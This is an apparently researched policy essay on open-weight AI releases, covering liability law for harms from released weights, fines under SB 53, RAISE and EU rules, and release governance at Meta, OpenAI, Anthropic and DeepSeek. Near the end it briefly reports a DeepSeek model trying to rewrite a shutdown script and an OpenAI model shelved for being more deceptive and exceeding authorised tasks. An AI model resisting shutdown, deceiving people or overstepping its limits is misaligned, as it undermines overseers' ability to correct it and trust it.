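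Z.ai was fairly well known by then, but much of the criticism came from a country whose government was already suspicious of the company. In China, the same findings could serve as advertising. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times headlined its report *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* ("Anthropic report names Zhipu's GLM-5.3, says its cybersecurity abilities have grown"). The article quoted Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards only after reporting that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview. Two weeks before Anthropic's report, Z.ai had said that 100 security firms were using its models and that cybersecurity was the first specialised field to bring it substantial revenue.

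Openness did not seem to deter investors either. Zhipu AI's shares rose 32.8% on the first trading day after it announced GLM-5.2 and promised its weights, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* (Chang, 2026). Part of the rise may have been unrelated to the weights, because Anthropic had just suspended access to two of its best models, citing a US government order.

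Z.ai wants foreign customers, so foreign opinion still matters to it, but it has more to fear from its own government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in China, Beijing's reaction could harm its developer far more than any criticism in the American press.

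### The cases that nobody hears about

The publicised cases probably understate the influence of reputation in one respect. Companies seldom announce that they dropped a release because their lawyers or press officers objected, so outsiders see the releases that went ahead despite the risk of criticism. Developers may also do some of their pre-release testing to avoid a scandal.

The record leaves out harms that nobody noticed or traced to a model, and reputation could not act as a check in those cases. Journalists also prefer to cover large companies and shocking uses. A military connection or child abuse gets attention that a thousand small frauds do not, even if the frauds do more harm in total. Transformer criticised DeepSeek for reporting no safety tests of V3.2, but without a known victim, there was little to keep the story in the news.

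A fairer sample would include every major release and every release that a developer postponed or abandoned, all tracked for several years. Outsiders could list the published models using Hugging Face, but only the developers could identify the others.

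## What a harmful release would cost the developer in law

A court can order a developer to pay for harm. In the earlier examples, the developer pays for 5% of the harm to others (*λ*), and the law is one guide to whether that assumption is realistic.

Suppose a stranger in the United States downloads a company's model weights, fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals, and uses it to attack a regional power network. The attack causes $1 billion in damage: $400 million in injuries and wrecked equipment, and $600 million in income that businesses lose during the outage. The stranger has no money, so the victims sue the developer.

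### Whether the developer owed the victims anything

The victims would probably sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its breach of that duty caused their injury. The standard of proof is a likelihood of more than 50%, according to Lawfare, an online legal journal. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in American law.

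Giving the model away would not exempt the developer from liability. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the belief in such an exemption relies on an old, discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits.

The kind of damage is a bigger obstacle, because negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The businesses might therefore recover little of their $600 million, and a pensioner who lost savings to a fraudster would face a similar difficulty.

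Even for the other $400 million, a judge could rule that the developer had no duty to prevent the crime. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. But Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that someone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that helps people write emails is more like the car, and one that can take over a power network more like the anthrax. In a 2024 RAND report quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), Ramakrishnan and two colleagues expected states to differ on AI as they do on guns.

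The developer would also blame the stranger who used the model to commit the crime. That defence is weak if the release was careless because such a crime was likely. It may also be fairly easy to prove that the crime was foreseeable, because many developers publish tests of how well their models can hack.

If sued, a developer could cite a worst-case fine-tuning test as proof of care, but the victims could cite it as proof that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer with a commercial reason to release its model would then also have a legal reason not to examine the model's risks too closely.

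### Which model, and whether it mattered

The victims must next prove that the stranger used this developer's model. If investigators can only narrow it down to three equally likely models, the chance that it was any given one is 33%, and under the ordinary rule none of the three developers pays. A developer that offered its model only through an API would have records of its use. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation can therefore reward developers for releasing weights, the riskier choice, although a jury may also blame a developer for doing so without good reason.

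Courts sometimes relax the rule that plaintiffs must prove whose product harmed them. When women harmed by the drug DES could not identify which company had made their mothers' pills, California's supreme court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Extending this approach to AI would be difficult because the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do.

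If the victims do identify the model, the developer can reply that the stranger would otherwise have used a rival's model. This legal version of the "someone else will release it anyway" argument may be less effective in California, where the test is whether the careless act was a "substantial factor" in the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

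The victims must also show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the damage. If the developer skipped a worst-case test, they must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have withheld the weights or made them safer. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this a serious weakness of negligence law. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often help victims who have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that if a careless act raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the act caused it.

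Under product liability, victims might not have to prove carelessness, at least for some kinds of defect. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. Product liability also covers only commercial distribution. A non-profit's release would almost certainly fall outside it, but giving away a product to promote a company's other business may count as commercial. Zuckerberg's explanations of how Llama helped Meta could therefore help a plaintiff argue that its release was commercial.

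### What the licence can and cannot do

Licences for open models usually say that the developer offers the model "as is" and accepts no liability. Apache 2.0, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, contains such a clause. The clause can stop a company that downloaded the model from suing when the model fails, but it does not bind people who never agreed to it, such as the owner of a power network. According to Lawfare, the general duty of care does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

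Llama's licences required anyone who used the model to compensate Meta for third-party lawsuits arising from that use. In theory, Meta could recover any damages it paid to victims from the user who harmed them, but not if that user had no money.

Rules against misuse help the developer only a little. The developer can say that it forbade attacks on infrastructure, for example, and a jury may give it some credit. But a ban on a particular crime also suggests that the developer foresaw that crime.

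### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Under it, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The maximum fine for one violation would equal 0.1% of the damage in the example and would not compensate the victims.

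California's SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents or breaking their own safety frameworks. Causing harm is not itself a violation. Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The stricter SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set fines for a first violation at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $50 million.

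SB 53 might not treat the attack as a catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the stranger directed closely would not qualify. The attack must also cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for presuming a systemic risk. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion fragments of training text to reach SB 53's threshold. The rule of thumb leaves out some later training that the act counts, but Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model of October 2026, may well have been exempt.

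New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones when she signed it in December 2025. Either law could indirectly cost a developer more than the fines, because a company that broke its own published framework would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

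### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if they were careful. It sets no overall limit on what they pay, and they cannot use a licence to exclude liability. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, praise this exclusion because it protects researchers, while a company that builds the free model into a commercial product remains liable for defects. A university could therefore publish weights without much fear of liability under the directive. A company that publishes them to win customers has less protection. A licence that shuts out some users may also not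 count as free and open source.

The directive would do little for the victims in this example even if they lived in Europe. It compensates only individuals, for injuries and damage to private property or data, so the network's owner could not use it to claim for damaged equipment. The developer could also argue that the model became defective only when the stranger removed its safeguards.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in sales, the maximum would be $3 billion. As with SB 53, the fines are for breaking the act's rules, so a company that followed them could publish a model that did great damage and not be fined under the act.

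### Lawsuits and insurance so far

Developers of hosted systems already face many lawsuits. Ramakrishnan lists cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, several of them brought by families who blame a chatbot for a suicide. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

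In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had also sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A ruling for California on foreseeability could help people harmed by open models, but this case differs from theirs because OpenAI itself was running the agents that did the hacking.

Copyright owners have sued Meta and Stability AI over training data. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models to make fake nude images. The operators were easier to find and blame than the models' developers. The absence of suits against developers over misuse of downloaded weights may also mean that victims do not know which model was used to harm them.

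Some insurers are limiting their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage involving generative AI from general business liability cover. A developer with such a clause in its policy still owes the same damages, but there is less money for victims if the developer cannot pay.

### Should developers pay more?

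Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI should pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. American law already imposes this rule, called strict liability, on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a similar case on the grounds that a serious risk can remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. This reasoning fits weight releases well, since a developer can test a model thoroughly, still misjudge its risks, and be unable to undo the release.

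Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would lead developers to withhold some useful AI models, as in the earlier economic model. Ramakrishnan also argues that a company facing bankruptcy whether or not it had been careful would have less reason to take extra care, because care would no longer be a defence.

Nobel and colleagues worry most about small developers. An open model can have hundreds of descendants within weeks, and its original developer cannot monitor them. Nobel and colleagues criticise SB 1047 for holding developers responsible for other people's changes. They do not ask for immunity, but they want open developers to face no stricter rules than closed ones, and large companies such as Meta to bear more responsibility than universities.

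SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few universities could afford, so it is too strong to say that its liability would have ended open release by universities. They could still have been harmed indirectly if liability had deterred large companies from publishing weights, because many universities build on those weights.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that no American law shields software from these suits. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter and now works at OpenAI, argues that innovation often depends on limited exposure to them. Congress could create a shield, as it did for gun makers in 2005.

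Some proposals fall between strict liability and immunity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes one in which developers get immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. This could remove the legal reason to avoid testing, but victims would lose their claims, so the audits would have to prevent a good deal of harm to make up for that loss. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) suggests treating free code like donated food and blood. Legislators have given donors of these limited protection but not general immunity.

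### How much of the billion the developer would pay

Nobody has data on such cases, so the percentages in this table are guesses. Each row assumes that the victims have succeeded in the rows above, and all three columns assume that the developer can pay.

| | Bad for victims | Middle | Good for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims identify the model and can sue its developer | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| The court finds a duty and carelessness | 15% | 30% | 60% |
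| Victims prove that the carelessness caused the damage | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Part of the $1 billion that the developer must pay | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Expected payment | $0.9 million | $24 million | $235 million |
| Share of the harm, *λ* | 0.1% | 2.4% | 24% |

The fourth row depends partly on how a state divides damages among those at fault. If a jury assigns the developer a quarter of the blame for the $400 million in injuries and wrecked equipment, some states would make it pay only $100 million, while others could make it pay the full $400 million because the stranger cannot pay. The 80% figure assumes that the court also awards $400 million of the businesses' lost income.

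The outer columns assume that all the uncertainties resolve in the same direction, so 1% to 10% is a more reasonable range, which includes the 5% assumed earlier. In the earlier example of a risky model, the developer would have withheld the weights only if its share exceeded 20%, so present law would probably not have stopped the release. For a developer in China with no American assets, the share may be close to zero, because a victim who won in an American court would struggle to collect the money.

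Access through an API would raise the share. If the developer's records increased the chance of identifying the model to 90% and nothing else changed, the middle estimate would rise from 2.4% to 5.4%. Strict liability for open weights would raise the share more, because victims would not need to prove carelessness. If they had a 70% chance of proving that the model caused the damage, the share would be about 11%. It would exceed 20% only if they could also recover most of the lost income or identify the model much more often.

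Courts could also reduce the developer's share. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that only particular applications should create liability, not the general models behind them. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but if judges adopted it, the developer in this example would owe the victims nothing.

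## Company rules on who can stop a release

In most countries no authority can forbid a dangerous release, and courts would probably make the developer pay for only a small part of the harm. Stopping a release therefore usually falls to people inside the company, but their refusal has little effect if the person they refuse can overrule or replace them. The table shows who holds these powers at four developers in late 2026.

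| | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block a release | Who can replace the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | The board, if its reviews are binding | Zuckerberg, who controls most votes |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | A safety committee of the non-profit | The non-profit's board |
| Anthropic | Unclear from its prospectus | Unclear from its prospectus | The board, if it takes up the question | A trust for four directors, shareholders for three |
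| DeepSeek | Staff who assess the model's risks | An ethics committee, for the more capable open models | Nobody outside the company | Probably the founder, who controls the company |

### Meta's executives

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the safety framework it published in April 2026, names two decision-makers. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessment, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. Together they assign each model a risk level based on tests of the model without its safeguards. One passage lets either of them approve a model, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

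Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, also leads the laboratory that builds the models. The director who might object to a release works for Wang and depends on him for staff, money and computing power. Meta promises that employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports will go to Wang and the director as well as to an internal governance team. That team reviews risk management from time to time and the board oversees compliance, but the framework gives neither an explicit veto.

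### The board's new role

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that it would not be in his own interest, Meta's or the world's for him or anyone else to be "a sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was therefore giving its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do the same, since their chief executives also had extensive authority over releases.

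This gives the directors clear power over the criteria, but it is less clear whether they must finish a review before Meta publishes the weights, or whether they can block a model that fails.

Muse Spark Open was the first major test of the arrangement. On the day Zuckerberg announced the directors' new role, Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Blocking the release would have meant breaking the chief executive's public promise.

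When Meta released the model in October, it said the model met its thresholds. Meta could have said this after a full review by the directors or after a decision by Wang alone, so it is not evidence that the board used its new power. The board could remove the doubt by publishing a short statement with each release, giving the criteria and the result of any vote.

The directors can raise a concern without Zuckerberg, who chairs the board. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* let the lead independent director add items to the agenda, call a special board meeting, or gather the independent directors separately. But a lead independent director who uses these powers against Zuckerberg still needs his votes to stay on the board.

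### Control without most of the shares

Zuckerberg calls Meta a founder-controlled company. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, seven holding companies linked to him had about 56.1% of the votes on 20 October 2026. That day, five days after the release of Muse Spark Open, the companies approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent, so Meta held no shareholder meeting and needed no other votes.

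The new shares let Meta raise money and pay staff without reducing anyone's voting power. They can also let Zuckerberg reduce his financial stake while keeping his control. Suppose a founder has 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public has 800 shares with one vote each. The founder has 56% of the votes but only 11% of the shares. The company then gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold, and the founder sells his 100 non-voting shares. He now owns 5.6% of the company and still has 56% of the votes. If a disastrous release cut the company's value by $100 billion, he would lose $5.6 billion instead of $11 billion.

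Zuckerberg signed an agreement that restricts his sales of the new shares. Under that agreement, Meta can issue further non-voting shares only if its share price reaches very ambitious targets. A special committee of independent directors with no stake in the change reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it.

The committee shows that Meta can separate directors from its founder when his money is at stake, and Meta could use a similar committee for releases. But the committee protected shareholders, who can sue if a controlling owner enriches himself at their expense. Outsiders whom a published model might harm have no comparable claim on the directors, who could in good faith approve a release that served Meta's shareholders but was bad for everyone else.

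In September, Zuckerberg distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown, saying it was up to each AI company to ensure that its technology was safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). At Meta, that leaves safety to a board whose members he can replace.

### Meta's earlier experiment with independence

Meta has tried to limit its own power before. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, whose outside experts review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* explains that a trust owns the company behind the board, an arrangement meant to protect the members' judgement from Meta, though Meta's own directors have no such protection.

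The Oversight Board has sometimes changed Meta's decisions. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but ruled that the suspension could not be open-ended, and Meta then set a term of two years. Meta is bound by the board's rulings on individual posts but not by its policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

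A similar body for model releases would need authority over the largest decisions as well as the routine ones. It would also have to rule before a release, because a later ruling could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them, which is reasonable for posts that Meta can restore or delete.

### How Meta's rules on open weights changed

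The 2025 version of Meta's rules, the *Frontier AI Framework*, applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. The 2026 version also covers models that are probably more dangerous than Meta's earlier ones, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The change log in the 2026 framework records two changes that pull in opposite directions:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
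| Main standard for high or critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response to critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |

The new standard is stricter because a model that made an attack much easier could contribute substantially to it without uniquely enabling it, if the attacker could have managed with a rival's model. But the response is more permissive, since Meta may now deploy a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

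Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises the same standards for open and closed models, but the tests differ, and the standards should be hard to meet for open weights. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, its testers must assume that attackers can retrain the model and must run a worst-case fine-tuning test, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

One of the framework's examples is poorly suited to open weights. To accept a model above moderate risk, Meta may require safe answers to at least 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions, and to at least 40% when testers use known tricks to bypass refusals. At the 40% minimum, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Meta says it may raise the threshold where a release carries more risk, but a refusal rate should count for very little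 once anyone can retrain the model.

The framework also lets Meta release a model's weights before publishing an updated safety report. When Meta moves a model from closed to open release, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2, it only has to update the report "promptly".

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December 2026 is more specific about open weights. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek assesses each model and places it in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

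| Tier | Model's position | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading models | Compare the risk with a red line, apply strict safeguards, test without guardrails, consider staged release, and get the committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading models | Show a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

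A red line here is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. L3 weights also need the committee's approval, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

DeepSeek tells its staff to prefer safeguards that still work after release, which is the right priority for weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. Such a test is closer to what a downloader gets than a test through the API, but it is weaker than a worst-case fine-tuning test.

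DeepSeek's tiers use the moving baseline described earlier, because a model's tier depends on how its scores compare with those of competing models. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 70 on a hacking test, while the strongest open model scores 65 and the leading closed one 85. The model is in L2, so the committee must approve it. If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

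Meta avoids part of this problem because its framework covers catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a danger still counts even if a rival's model already makes it possible. 程 reports that DeepSeek's staff must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. That record would show a danger growing in small steps, but DeepSeek could still release an L1 model without the committee's approval.

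The required margin for L3 is sensible because it allows for errors in the estimate. Its value depends on its size, and 程 lists measuring it as an unsolved problem. DeepSeek keeps the record of the margin internally, but it promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders could then find a weak argument, but only once the weights were available to download.

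The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will therefore judge a product that their own teams built or hope to promote. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, so a committee of his employees could probably not resist him for long. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

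DeepSeek had little practice with the policy by early December. According to 程, the company had earlier commissioned the Concordia AI assessment that found its model trying to rewrite a shutdown script. Because DeepSeek sought the test itself, it is less likely to have written the policy only to limit embarrassment over the result.

### Rules that depend on rivals' rules

Some closed developers have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. In the April 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly said the company "might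 decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. Meta's 2026 framework has no such clause.

These clauses turn the "someone else will release it anyway" argument into a rule. They are easier to defend for a closed model, because the developer can restore its safeguards if the rival withdraws its system or defenders catch up. A developer that published weights for the same reason could not reverse the decision, and would also give the next developer a reason to relax its own safeguards.

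### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the company divides control. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and their votes decide three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove the other four.

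A majority of Anthropic's directors can therefore oppose the founders without losing their seats, unlike Meta's directors. Changing the arrangement would need substantial agreement among several parties. Its weak point is the choice of trustees, since the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

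It is also unclear how much authority the board has over everyday decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust can replace directors who handle releases badly, but that takes time and would not retrieve weights that were already released. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so nobody has seen how the arrangement would work for that decision.

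### OpenAI's committee, and the limits of a board

OpenAI most clearly separates who advises, who decides and who can veto. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can require changes, and can halt a release even if it meets the company's own thresholds.

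The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025, an agreement with California's attorney general confirmed the committee's power and the foundation's right to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. OpenAI published gpt-oss nearly three months earlier, so that release did not test the agreement.

The committee is less separate from the company than this suggests, because many foundation directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation also owns 26% of the company, so halting a release could reduce the foundation's own wealth. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". As a precaution by OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in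 September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote.

OpenAI's history shows why a board's legal power may not be enough. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. OpenAI reinstated him four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. The episode still shows that a board with the right to overrule a chief executive can be unable to make its decision last. Employees who own shares may side with the chief executive if they think the board is endangering the company's value.

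Open weights would make this weakness worse, because published weights cannot be recalled. Opponents of a release would have to win every time the question came up, and a board that blocked a release but later gave way would only have delayed it.

### A shelved model and three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

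This is good evidence that a safety finding can stop a valuable product. Public accounts do not show whether staff, Altman or the committee made the decisive objection. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers do not want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that obeyed every customer but could help a stranger make a weapon would be a harder test of the company's concern for outsiders.

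Other developers have accepted delays too. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Both companies could go ahead with the training later and still keep their weights private. Neither had to give up a product for good, whereas a company that depends on open releases might have to if it refused to publish a model's weights.

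Less than two weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said it was his job to talk to METR, the outside evaluator that had earlier reviewed the gpt-oss tests, but that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

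Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company needs some secrecy, for example to protect unreleased weights from theft. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, the harm was done whether or not the dismissals were justified. The committee can halt a release only if somebody tells it what is wrong, and employees who fear for their jobs may say less.

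The timing of a warning matters more for open weights. The evidence against releasing them is usually confidential before the release. Employees can speak more freely once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to stop the release.
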